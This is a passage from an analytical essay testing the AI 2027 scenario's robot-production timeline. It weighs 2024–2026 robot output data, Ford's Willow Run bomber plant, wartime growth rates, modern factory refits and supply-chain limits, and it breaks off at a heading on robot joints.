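Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes the same request more broadly, arguing that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely work out how difficult it would be to build the things they expect from it. Epoch quotes Cotra's own prediction that, within a year or two, superhuman AI might develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. It finds very rapid improvement in AI plausible but says that nobody has shown that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding such technologies back.

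Epoch proposes that researchers define one technology exactly, state what AI they are assuming, and estimate how long that AI would take to build the technology or what resources it would need. The assumptions would include the number of AI workers, their speed, and the robots or other equipment they control. Researchers could then change an assumption, such as making the AI think a hundred times as fast, and see how much the estimate changes. Epoch could name only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build and expand.

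Epoch has a good answer to the complaint that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Researchers can first consider what a billion AI systems only as good as the best human experts could build within a few years. Smarter systems could build those things too. If the expert-level systems couldn't build something, the two sides would at least know which extra ability they were arguing about.

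This kind of engineering on paper has precedents. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel. Epoch admits that it chose successful examples and that such work is better at showing that something is possible than at predicting when it will happen.

The date is the hard part of AI 2027's forecast to support. A study of the kind Epoch wants could start with one car plant, the existing workforce and a million AI engineers. It would list every machine and part the plant lacked for making robots, who could supply each one and how long the order would take. The essential item with the longest wait would set the earliest date for the first robot.

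## How many robots the world made from 2024 to 2026

Denain and Rivière (2026) have already done part of this work for the robot industry as a whole. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, they asked how quickly factories could multiply their output if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. They compared current growth in robot output with how fast production of tanks, drones and other goods grew after sudden jumps in demand, then worked out which factories and components would run short. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build robots.

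The estimate is general and doesn't respond to AI 2027, so it can't show what a superintelligent manager could achieve. But a superintelligence would have to start with the same factories, and the report gives the broadest count of the robots they make.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
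| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

The world made about 2,000 wheeled robots for every humanoid. Output is growing fastest for the two kinds of robot made in the smallest numbers. Output of arms, which do most of the robot work in today's factories, has been growing slowly.

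### Industrial robots

The most careful counts are of industrial robots, the programmable machines, usually arms, that weld, lift and assemble things in factories. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, collects these counts every year. The table shows its latest figures, from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, alongside those for the previous year, from Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade* and China Daily (2025).

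| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New robots installed worldwide | 542,076 | over 600,000 |
| New robots installed in China | 295,000 | 354,000 |
| China's share of new robots | 54% | 59% |
| Robots at work worldwide | about 4.66 million | about 5 million |

Annual robot installations had been flat for several years before 2025. Factories installed more than 500,000 robots each year from 2021 to 2024, and the 2024 total was 2% below the 2022 peak. Installations then rose 11% in 2025, but almost all of the increase came from China. The rest of the world installed roughly 247,000 robots in 2024 and about the same number in 2025. Installations rose 12% in the United States and also grew in India and Brazil, but these gains only offset falls in Japan, Germany and elsewhere.

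This matters for AI 2027 because in its story two countries race to build robots. American factories installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025, about one for every nine installed in China. Chinese manufacturers also supplied 195,000 of the robots that Chinese factories bought. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026), Chinese metal and machinery firms installed 78,700 robots, 44% more than the year before. Such firms would presumably make many of the parts and machine tools for a larger robot industry. If both governments opened special economic zones now, China's would start with far more automated factories nearby.

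The federation expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of a little under 8% a year from 2025. The forecast makes no allowance for superintelligence, so it doesn't contradict AI 2027. It does show how little makers and buyers of industrial robots need to expand to meet the demand they foresee.

### Humanoids

Counts of humanoids are rougher. TechNode (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Omdia that about 13,000 shipped in 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) expects shipments to grow 210% to more than 50,000 in 2026, which implies about 16,000 in 2025. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites a count by China's state news agency of 14,400 from Chinese producers alone, roughly 80% of the world total. That implies about 18,000 worldwide.

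Output in 2024 was much smaller. Denain and Rivière's trend line doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, which implies that about 4,000 humanoids were made in 2024 and about 250 in 2022.

The next table shows which companies shipped the robots. The 2025 figures come from Omdia, except those for the smaller makers, which come from Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. The 2026 figures come from Counterpoint. Those for the third quarter are the market shares in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, multiplied by a world total of 16,000.

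| Maker | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | 5,168 | about 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree (China) | 4,200 | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTech (China) | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| Galbot (China) | no figure | over 1,100 | about 800 |
| Leju (China) | 150–500 | 650 | not in top five |
| Tesla, Figure, Agility (US) | 150–500 each | not in top five | not in top five |
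| World | about 13,000 | over 22,000 | over 16,000 |

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, at least twice as many as in all of 2025. If fourth-quarter shipments only matched the third quarter's, the year's total would be about 54,000.

The research firms disagree about the details. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm, which counted 19,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, including 8,400 from AgiBot and 5,900 from Unitree. *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, ranks Unitree first for 2025 with 5,500 robots, ahead of AgiBot.

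Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) explains that AgiBot sells a series with a human-like torso on wheels, and that Unitree has complained for months that such machines shouldn't count. Unitree would probably lead if only two-legged robots were counted. The dispute matters to two companies competing for investors, but much less here, because the 2025 total was tiny beside 12 million whether the world shipped 13,000 humanoids or 18,000.

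### Why the six-month doubling is a poor guide

Denain and Rivière extend the humanoid trend as an exercise and get a world with about 75 million humanoids in 2031. They don't believe the result, partly because growth is easy from a base this small. Agility Robotics, for example, has announced a capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year for its American factory. One more factory that actually produced at that rate would have raised the world's humanoid output in 2025 by more than 60%, but it would add less than 0.1% to the output of an industry that made 12 million a year.

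They also doubt that today's customers resemble those a mass market would need. Most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or publicity. A theme park or laboratory may buy a few dozen, but those orders are a poor guide to how many a warehouse would buy if the robots could do the job.

Results for 2026 weakly support this caution. Growth of 210% in a year means doubling in a little over seven months. The figures for individual makers are stronger evidence. AgiBot shipped slightly fewer robots in the third quarter than in an average quarter of the first half, and UBTech accounted for about half of the industry's increase. Much of UBTech's rise came from a new lifelike model for reception desks, exhibitions and guided tours. Growth that depends on one company's new product can easily stall, or jump again when another company has a success.

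The trend still has some value as evidence. Few makers have invested in highly automated production lines, because demand hasn't required them, so production may have room to grow fast if the robots become useful. Denain and Rivière trust the trend for quadrupeds more. Customers already use quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance, and Chinese makers have cut prices to about $1,600 for a basic model, more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics.

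### What companies promised and what they delivered

Companies often announce how many robots a factory could make, and headlines can make these figures look like actual production. The clearest case is Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that it would make 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025. Finxter's *10,000 Humanoid Surgeons?!* (2025) quotes him describing an internal plan for roughly 10,000 and saying the company will probably end up with "several thousand".

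Hawkins (2026), in *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, thought it unlikely that Tesla had reached the lower target of 5,000 robots. Omdia estimated that the company had made 150 to 500. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports a higher estimate by Counterpoint, which put Tesla's share at nearly 5% of the world's humanoids. That is about 800 robots, or about a sixth of the lower target.

| Maker and period | Target or announced capacity | Units made or shipped |
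|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2025 | target of 5,000 | about 150 to 800, on outside estimates |
| Tesla, 2026 | California line with a planned capacity of 1 million a year | production began in October, no figure disclosed |
| Agility, current rate | capacity of 10,000 a year | about 150 to 500 a year |
| UBTech, 2026 | 5,000 of its factory model, Walker S | about 4,200 of all models by September |

UBTech first expected to ship 2,000 to 3,000 Walker S robots in 2026 but raised the figure during the year, so not every maker overpromises. Its shipments so far don't show that it will reach 5,000, however, because they include the new reception robots. Planned deployments are also different from deliveries. AgiBot, for example, expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026.

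Tesla began producing its Optimus robot in October 2026 in Fremont, California, in space that had held two of its car lines. It told shareholders that these were its first production-quality robots and that the process was suitable for a commercial product. But it described the factory as being in an initial ramp and gave no production figure, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The first robots go to an internal training programme to collect data, not to customers. iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* (2026) reports that Tesla is also building a line in Texas with a projected capacity of 10 million robots a year.

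Musk's new goal is 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. He told investors that it would take at least a year and that the early stages would be slow. About 10,000 components and manufacturing details still need debugging, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026) describes a nearer goal of 1,000 a week. In December, six weeks after production began, Musk still said large-scale production could come around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

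AI 2027's assumption that companies such as Tesla will already have large robot fleets depends a lot on whether Musk is right. At 20,000 a week, Tesla would enter 2028 making about 87,000 humanoids a month, nearly as many as AI 2027 expects OpenBrain to get from a tenth of the American car industry. If Tesla fell short by the same proportion as it did in 2025, by Counterpoint's estimate, it would be making about 14,000 a month. Tesla's record so far makes the lower number more likely, but the company is setting up a line to make a million a year, so it has clearly invested much more than it had in 2025.

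### What buyers use humanoids for

Few of the humanoids that makers ship go to factories. El Diario Web gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% |
| Research and producing training data | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

On these shares, about 2,800 humanoids went into manufacturing worldwide in six months and about 1,100 into logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments. Counterpoint's figures may be consistent with this if "commercial" includes hired performers and shop guides, because its shares for everything except research and training data also add up to about 70%.

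In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places. Counterpoint analyst Ethan Qi, quoted by IT之家, says factory and warehouse robots are still at the proof-of-concept stage and expects more visible growth there in the first half of 2027.

Some humanoids do have real factory jobs. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's latest robot takes mixed parts out of containers and places them on trolleys in the order the assembly line needs. Other machines then pull the trolleys to the line, where people fit the parts to the cars (Küstür 2026, *BMW’nin yeni fabrika çalışanı Figure 03 robotu oldu*). AgiBot's wheeled robots load machines and help with assembly at Chinese makers of electronics and car parts. Galbot's project to use robots in pharmacies has moved from trials to everyday operation.

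These jobs are useful but far from the general work that the AI 2027 scenario requires. A robot that can sort parts for one model of car may still be unable to help install a press or rewire a production line. Shops are also a hard test, because robots working all day among constantly changing stock soon show faults that laboratory tests miss.

Tesla's own account supports Timothy Lee's worry about durability. *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Musk told investors engineers still had to improve Optimus's design so that it could work safely for long periods without frequent repairs. He also said that much software work remained before it could do a wide range of jobs on its own. He hopes to solve the remaining design and reliability problems by the end of 2027.

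Better software might make existing humanoids useful, as Ajeya Cotra argues, but there are few of them. Makers shipped roughly 55,000 from the start of 2025 to September 2026. That is less than two days' output at a million a month, and many are small models for shows and classrooms. The five million industrial robots already at work offer much more potential. Most can't move themselves to a new job, but a system that could reprogram them quickly might get much more work out of them before any new robots arrived.

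### Prices and a crowded market

Humanoids already cost less than the $100,000 starting price in Benjamin Todd's calculation. In the first half of 2026, AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids and had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan, about $300 million. That is roughly $30,000 per robot, and the average price is lower if some of the revenue came from services or other products. Musk has mentioned about $20,000 for Optimus, but Tesla hasn't confirmed a price.

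Todd was pricing humanoid robots that can replace workers, and most of those on sale can't. Their low prices don't show that humanoid labour has become cheap ahead of schedule, but they do suggest that motors, frames and batteries for a basic humanoid are not especially expensive. The cost of a capable one will therefore depend heavily on its hands and on how long it lasts.

China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Many of them must be selling very few robots, because Counterpoint Research's top five companies made 86% of world shipments in the first half of 2026, and all other makers together shipped only about 3,000 humanoids. According to Counterpoint, Smart Analytics Global ranks the same five companies in the same order.

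Even Unitree, a leading company, has found the market difficult. Its revenue rose by about 70% in the third quarter of 2026, but its profit fell by 17% as its spending rose. Its shares lost more than half their peak value after it listed in Shanghai in August. Analysts in Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026) attribute the fall in its shares to a high initial valuation, not a decline in the company's technology.

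Having too many robot makers and too few customers is bad for investors, but it might help the planners in AI 2027. A government that suddenly wanted robots could order them from dozens of firms that already have engineers, designs and perhaps idle equipment. It is unclear how much these firms could add to production, since a firm that has assembled 50 robots by hand may have little that would help it make 50,000.

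### A million a month against this baseline

The million robots a month in AI 2027 would add up to 12 million a year. How extreme that is depends almost entirely on what counts as a robot.

| If the robots were all | Made in 2025 | 12 million a year would be |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 750 times as many |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | about 150 times as many |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 21 times as many |
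| Drones | about 16 million | three quarters as many |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | a little over a third as many |

The five rows total about 50 million robots, so on the loosest definition the world already makes about four million a month. That is not an industrial revolution. Factories can make drones and robot vacuums, with their motors, sensors and batteries, in enormous numbers, but these machines don't have to do factory work such as lifting a car door or holding a tool steady to a fraction of a millimetre.

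AI 2027's own definition falls somewhere in between. It includes self-driving vehicles, which could make up much of the total. Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter of 2026, or about 160,000 a month, so about six companies of its size could reach a million a month. Tesla's driver-assistance system still needs a person to supervise it, so the cars would need better software to count as self-driving.

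Industrial robot arms are probably the fairest comparison for the scenario's factory equipment. On the federation's forecast, factories would install roughly 700,000 of them in 2027. To reach 12 million a year by the end of 2028, output would have to double about four times in a year, though its last doubling took most of a decade.

For humanoids, the comparison should also start from output in 2027 rather than 2025. Denain and Rivière sketch a path in which growth slows somewhat and the world makes about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Reaching a million a month would then require a 60-fold increase, or about six doublings. Output would have to double every two months throughout 2028 in AI 2027's race ending, and about every three weeks in the slowdown ending, which allows four or five months from the first factory purchase.

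Tesla's target would change this calculation the most. If the company reached 20,000 humanoids a week on top of everyone else's output, the world would enter 2028 making about 1.2 million a year, and production would still have to grow tenfold in months, instead of sixtyfold.

The zones might need far fewer humanoids than that. If nine tenths of AI 2027's robots were vehicles and fixed machinery, the zones would need 100,000 humanoids a month, or 1.2 million a year. That is about 75 times the output of 2025, but slightly more than Tesla plans to make on its Fremont line alone.

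## How fast factories can be built or converted

To make a million robots a month, robot makers would need far more factory space than they have. In AI 2027, much of that space comes from converted car plants. Kokotajlo and colleagues think superintelligences could convert the plants about five times as fast as American industry switched to war production in World War II. Their main wartime example is Ford's Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan.

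Ford's managers and engineers switched from cars to bombers, but Willow Run was a new factory built on farmland, not a converted one.

### Three years at Willow Run

According to the writer Samantha Quigley, the American car companies said in 1940 that they could make all the parts for the bombers the country needed, and by December attention had shifted to one model, the B-24. In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of manufacturing, went to San Diego to see how Consolidated Aircraft built it. According to Sherman and Shackman's *Willow Run's Glory Days*, workers there fitted the main sections individually, so no two aircraft were the same, and did the final assembly outdoors. Consolidated was aiming for one bomber a day. By four o'clock the next morning Sorensen had sketched a $200 million plant that would make one an hour.

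Most of the dates below come from Sherman and Shackman. The earlier date for the first aircraft comes from The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*, and the later date for the hourly rate comes from The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

| Date | Event | Months since the plan |
|---|---|---|
| January 1941 | Sorensen sketches the plant | 0 |
| April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 3 |
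| November 1941 | Production begins | 10 |
| June to September 1942 | Ford completes its first B-24 | 17–20 |
| January 1943 | 31 aircraft in the month | 24 |
| June 1943 | 190 aircraft in the month | 29 |
| March or April 1944 | 453 aircraft in 468 working hours | 38–39 |

Putting up the building took less time than the rest of the work. Ford needed more than 30,000 dies, the shaped blocks that press sheet metal into parts, enough for eight or nine new car models. Nine hundred people worked day and night, seven days a week, to design the most important tools. Meanwhile, the Army issued eight sets of changes to the aircraft's design between September 1940 and December 1941. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, so each change meant slow and expensive work on the assembly line.

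Ford also had trouble housing its workers. By early 1942 there were no rooms to rent within 15 miles of the plant, and some landlords let the same bed to two people on different shifts. Henry Ford at first refused to build housing. The federal government built dormitories and small houses instead, but the first of them, with room for 3,000 people, didn't open until early 1943. By the end of that year Ford employed 42,331 people at the plant.

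Ford's Willow Run plant produced just 56 bombers in 1942, and other companies assembled most of those from its parts. People called the plant "Willit Run?", and Senator Harry Truman brought a committee to investigate.

Ford may have managed the project badly, which would leave a superintelligence plenty of waste to remove. One chapter of the official history of the American air forces, *The Production Record*, reports that Ford started production later than most aircraft makers because it struggled to adapt its car-making methods. But Truman's committee decided that Willow Run compared favourably with any other aircraft plant in the country. If the committee was right, many of Ford's troubles were normal for a company making something unfamiliar. Another part of the history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, says more generally that any industry that took on a complicated new weapon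 risked long delays, especially over tooling.

The best historical evidence for AI 2027's multiplier comes from a study cited in *The Production Record*. It found that the time aircraft companies needed to expand their management was one of the main limits on the speed of the whole wartime expansion. The five largest aircraft makers averaged 3,500 employees each in 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later, and they had to spread their few experienced people across new plants hundreds of miles apart. A million superintelligent managers would remove the limit on management at once.

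However, better management would have to provide almost all of the speed-up. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes Willow Run's speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented people in charge, and Ford's experience building and staffing factories. AI 2027's planners would have the same money and support, so those can't explain why they would be five times as fast.

Scaling up production five times as fast as Willow Run did would take just under eight months. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 allows only four or five months between the first factory purchase and a million robots a month, which is eight to ten times as fast as Willow Run. The race ending allows about a year, which is only a little over three times as fast.

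### More output, lower productivity

Alexander Field, an economist at Santa Clara University, thinks it is wrong to say that the war made American industry more efficient, a familiar story that includes Willow Run's eventual success. His claim is about factories' total factor productivity. Nobody disputes that they produced far more during the war, as Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) explains.

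The wartime figures below come from Field (2023), *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. The pre-war figure comes from Field (2025), *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, in which he answers his critics.

| Period | Annual change in manufacturing productivity |
|---|---|
| 1929–1941 | +3.05% |
| 1941–1944 | −3.7% |
| 1941–1945 | −5.1% |
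| 1941–1948 | −1.4% |

On these figures, American factories in 1944 produced about a tenth less from the same labour and capital than they had in 1941. Field attributes the fall to the sudden change in what they were making. Workers and machines that were good at one product had to switch to another. Shortages made this worse, as firms hoarded materials and production lines stopped and started. Most of what people learned was specific to particular weapons, so it lost its value when the country stopped making them.

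Other evidence seems to point the other way. *The Production Record* attributes the growth in aircraft output more to new production techniques than to extra workers or floor space. Between 1940 and 1944, the weight of aircraft produced rose 45-fold, while the workforce grew perhaps 16-fold. At Consolidated's San Diego plant, the labour needed to build a B-24's airframe fell from 24,800 hours to 14,500 in one year.

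Field accepts that costs fell for each product but argues that this doesn't prove the economy became more productive. He imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. It gets steadily better at making B-24s, then stops, changes its machine tools and starts making B-29s, which are very expensive at first. Costs fall almost all the time, yet the economy may be no more productive at the end than at the start.

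Estimates of wartime productivity depend on how many B-24s a B-29 was worth. The newer B-29 cost about three times as much, but it flew further and carried more. If it was three times as good, bomber prices may not have risen, and productivity would look better. Nobody can check, because only the government bought bombers. Field therefore puts more weight on his comparison of 1941 with 1948, when factories were mostly making goods for ordinary customers.

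According to Field, the economist Robert Gordon argued in 2016 that wartime mobilisation laid the foundations for the growth that followed, and has remained sceptical of Field's account. They disagree mainly about the post-war boom, which matters little to how fast factories can be built or converted. Even if Field is right, a government that wanted robots regardless of expense could accept lower productivity, as the American government in effect did with bombers.

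Field's bomber example is a bigger problem for AI 2027 than his statistics. The scenario's planners keep inventing better robots and better factories to make them. Each new design could make some tools useless and some experience irrelevant, as the Army's design changes did at Willow Run. A superintelligence might handle this better by designing robots that share most of their parts, or by keeping a worse design for longer. It would still have to choose between improving the robots and making a lot of them quickly.

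### How fast output has grown in emergencies

Willow Run was only one plant, but Denain and Rivière compare how fast whole industries grew before and after demand shocks (sudden jumps in what buyers want and will pay for). In the table, 2.8 means output multiplied by 2.8 each year. The doubling times are calculated from their figures.

| Product | Annual growth before | Annual growth after | Doubling time after |
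|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small first-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |

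In the cases considered most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2. The increase was larger for synthetic rubber, but that industry started from almost nothing and still took four years to build with government funding.

Drone production grew slowly on this measure, but it is encouraging for AI 2027 because it began in small workshops, without proper factories, and rose to more than two million a year. Drones are much simpler than humanoids, but some of the robots in the scenario are drones.

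Denain and Rivière aren't sure whether these cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. Demand for capable robots might be far stronger than demand for shells ever was, but wartime governments could order entire industries to change what they made.

The next calculation is arithmetic, not a forecast. If AI 2027's 12 million robots a year were all humanoids, output would have to grow 60-fold from the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière's path reaches by the end of 2027. At the best rate in the table, that would take:

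ln 60 / ln 4.65 ≈ 2.7 years

| If output grew like | Time to grow 60-fold | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | 2.7 years | 6 months |
| American fighter planes | 4.0 years | 10 months |
| Artillery shells since 2022 | 7.7 years | 19 months |

A fivefold speed-up of the two wartime cases would therefore meet the race ending's deadline of December 2028 but miss the slowdown ending's deadline of mid-2028. Growing five times as fast as synthetic rubber did would also mean doubling about every month, which no industry in the table came close to.

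If only a tenth of the robots were humanoids, humanoid output would have to grow sixfold. That would take about 14 months at the synthetic rubber rate and less than three months at five times that speed. But other factories would have to produce the other nine tenths of the robots at the same time.

Growth rates also leave out the initial delay. Ford took about a year and a half to produce its first complete bomber, then increased production quickly. Denain and Rivière expect the same pattern for robots. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think industry would spend much of 2028 building capacity rather than making robots. They assume ordinary managers would run this work, so the important question for AI 2027 is how much of that time a superintelligence could save.

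### What builders can do now

Tesla's Shanghai factory went from breaking ground to trial production of cars in eight months, according to Denain and Rivière, while Ford's Willow Run plant took 14 to 17 months to produce its first bomber. Tesla had the easier task, because a car is simpler than a bomber and Tesla was already making the same model in California.

| Project | Usual or recorded time |
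|---|---|
| New factory in China | 10–12 months, 6–9 at the fastest |
| New factory in most Western countries | two years or more |
| Full refit of an American car assembly plant | 6–10 months |
| Ford's Louisville plant, from petrol to electric cars | 8–10 months |

In China, builders can put up a new factory about as quickly as they could refit an old one, so conversion makes much more sense in the United States. Permit requirements may explain part of the difference between countries, and AI 2027's special economic zones would suspend many of these requirements.

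The scenario's timetable looks much less extreme when compared with modern refits. Its planners would have four or five months to convert a factory, so they would need to work about twice as fast as today's American managers do in an ordinary refit, not five or ten times as fast. But in an ordinary refit, a car company switches from one kind of car to another, keeps many of its suppliers, and has engineers who know what a finished car should be like. Switching from cars to robots would be a bigger change, and a factory may not reach full production as soon as its refit is finished.

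Willow Run's later conversion is a better example of speed. In 1953, after a fire destroyed its transmission plant, General Motors took over the old bomber factory, converted it in twelve weeks, and began making automatic transmissions there. That is well within AI 2027's timetable, and a transmission is a precise machine. But General Motors already had a working design and people who knew how to make it. Superintelligence could supply the design, but the experience would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the robot factories that AI 2027 assumes companies such as Tesla will have by then.

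Denain and Rivière's figures for floor space support AI 2027's rough guess that a converted car plant could make almost as many humanoid robots as it had made cars. Car factories make about 0.1 cars a year per square foot. Agility Robotics hopes to make 10,000 humanoids a year in a 70,000-square-foot factory, and if it reached 60% of that target, it would make about 0.09 per square foot. However, Agility's current output is far smaller, so the humanoid figure is based on what the company hopes to make.

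At the same density, making 12 million humanoids a year would take about 130 million square feet, slightly more than the whole American car industry would use at 0.1 cars per square foot. Willow Run reached its hourly rate with two nine-hour shifts, six days a week. AI 2027's factories run around the clock, which would give them about 55% more working hours than Willow Run if the machines could run continuously. This would help, but it would provide only a small part of the tenfold increase that the scenario projects by mid-2028.

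Finding workers should be easier. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers, then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. For 12 million a year, the total would be roughly 100,000 to 190,000 people. Ford employed more than 42,000 at Willow Run alone. Most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, and companies could train people while the factories were being built. The coached workers in AI 2027 might need even less training, but they would still need housing.

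### What Colossus shows

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, claimed that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. AI 2027 imagines almost a million superintelligences that are as far above Musk as Musk is above an ordinary construction manager. Its authors say they would have projected much faster growth if they had taken Huang's claim at face value.

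The data centre is Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk's company xAI put it in a former Electrolux appliance factory, so the building was already there. According to xAI and Nvidia, 100,000 of Nvidia's chips were running after 122 days. The more famous figure of 19 days covers only the time from the arrival of the first rack of computers to the start of training. Similar projects would normally take more than three years if 122 days was a tenth of the usual time, or about six months if 19 days was. Huang also had a reason to be generous, since xAI was a large customer.

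Even on the longer figure, Colossus was built remarkably fast, which is evidence that a determined manager can cut a lot of waiting out of a building project. But it resembles only part of a factory conversion. Crews can install thousands of identical racks at the same time, and the chips inside them arrive finished, after chip makers have spent years learning to produce them. A robot company would have to fit out its factory and then get the new machines to produce something that nobody had mass-produced before.

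### How much of the delay is removable?

Every conversion contains some delay that better management could remove and some that it couldn't. If a share *f* of the total time is removable, a perfect manager could speed up the project by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*). This is arithmetic again:

| Removable share of the time | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 67% | 3 times |
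| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

A fivefold speed-up therefore requires at least 80% of the time to be removable. If a superintelligence could only do that part of the work ten times as fast, the share would have to be 89%.

For Willow Run, 80% isn't absurd. It would mean at most eight of the 38 or 39 months were unavoidable. Ford spent seven months getting from bare ground to the start of production, and an existing building would have saved some of that. Ford took 18 to 22 months to get from the first bomber to one an hour, and much of that delay came from problems that good planning might have reduced, such as the housing shortage and changes to a design Ford had not chosen. But nobody has measured how much time each problem added.

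An 80% time saving is much harder to believe for a modern refit, where experienced managers have already removed much of the obvious waste. At five times the current speed, an American car plant would be refitted in five to nine weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the 1940s as their baseline, so they don't need refits to be this fast, but a claim of "five times faster" means little unless the baseline is stated.

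Judging from the cases above, the work might divide step by step as follows. An engineer might move some of the entries.

| Step | What better management could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawing, calculating, checking that parts fit | Building and testing prototypes |
| Ordering tools | Choosing suppliers, agreeing specifications and prices | Waiting in the supplier's queue |
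| Machining | Programming machines, scheduling, avoiding mistakes | Cutting and hardening the metal |
| Installation | Coordinating crews, waiting for missing parts | Clearing the old line, setting concrete, moving heavy equipment |
| Qualification (proving that the line makes good products) | Finding the cause of each fault | Running the line long enough for faults to appear |
| Training | Most classroom teaching | Practising until the work is fast and reliable |

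A superintelligence should save the most time on design. Ford needed 900 people to design its tools, whereas thousands of copies of the AI in AI 2027 could finish their designs in days. The AI could also overlap the steps by ordering machines before the design was complete and training workers before the machines arrived. Ford did some of this, which is one reason it made expensive changes later. An AI that could predict the final design more accurately would waste less.

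Qualification would probably be the hardest step to hurry. When a new line makes bad parts, a superintelligence might find the cause in minutes, but it would have to make more parts to confirm it. Some faults show up only after thousands of parts have been made, or after a robot has worked for months. An army in a hurry could skip the long tests and repair the robots that broke. During the war, the American air forces similarly kept assembly lines moving by letting factories build the standard model, then sending finished planes to separate centres for changes. This shifted much of the work to those centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak.

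The wait for tools depends on how many factories convert at once. One rich buyer can pay a toolmaker to put its order first, but in AI 2027, OpenBrain converts a tenth of the American car industry while China builds up its own zones, and toolmakers can't put all those orders first. Field notes that machine tools were already rationed in December 1941, when almost nothing else was and barely 5% of the defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place. Carmakers needed new tools too. When Ford began making aircraft engines at its Rouge plant, its existing tools met only about a tenth of its needs.

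The planners' best way to avoid the queue might be to design robots that a car plant's existing presses, welders and paint shops could make. Ford did a little of this at Willow Run. Consolidated's landing gear had a pivot with nearly a hundred welds that each needed an X-ray, and Ford's engineers replaced it with three large castings. A superintelligence could probably simplify a robot's frame and limbs in the same way. The joints and hands would be harder, because a car assembly plant has few machines that could make them.

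## Whether parts, materials and electricity could keep up

The new owners of a car plant would have to buy actuators, the units that move a robot's joints, from specialist suppliers. Actuators account for 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, which the consultancy wrote partly for potential suppliers. Sensors account for another 10–20% and computing for 10–15%. McKinsey considers actuator suppliers among the least ready for mass production, mostly because robot makers have ordered so few actuators.

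### What is inside a joint

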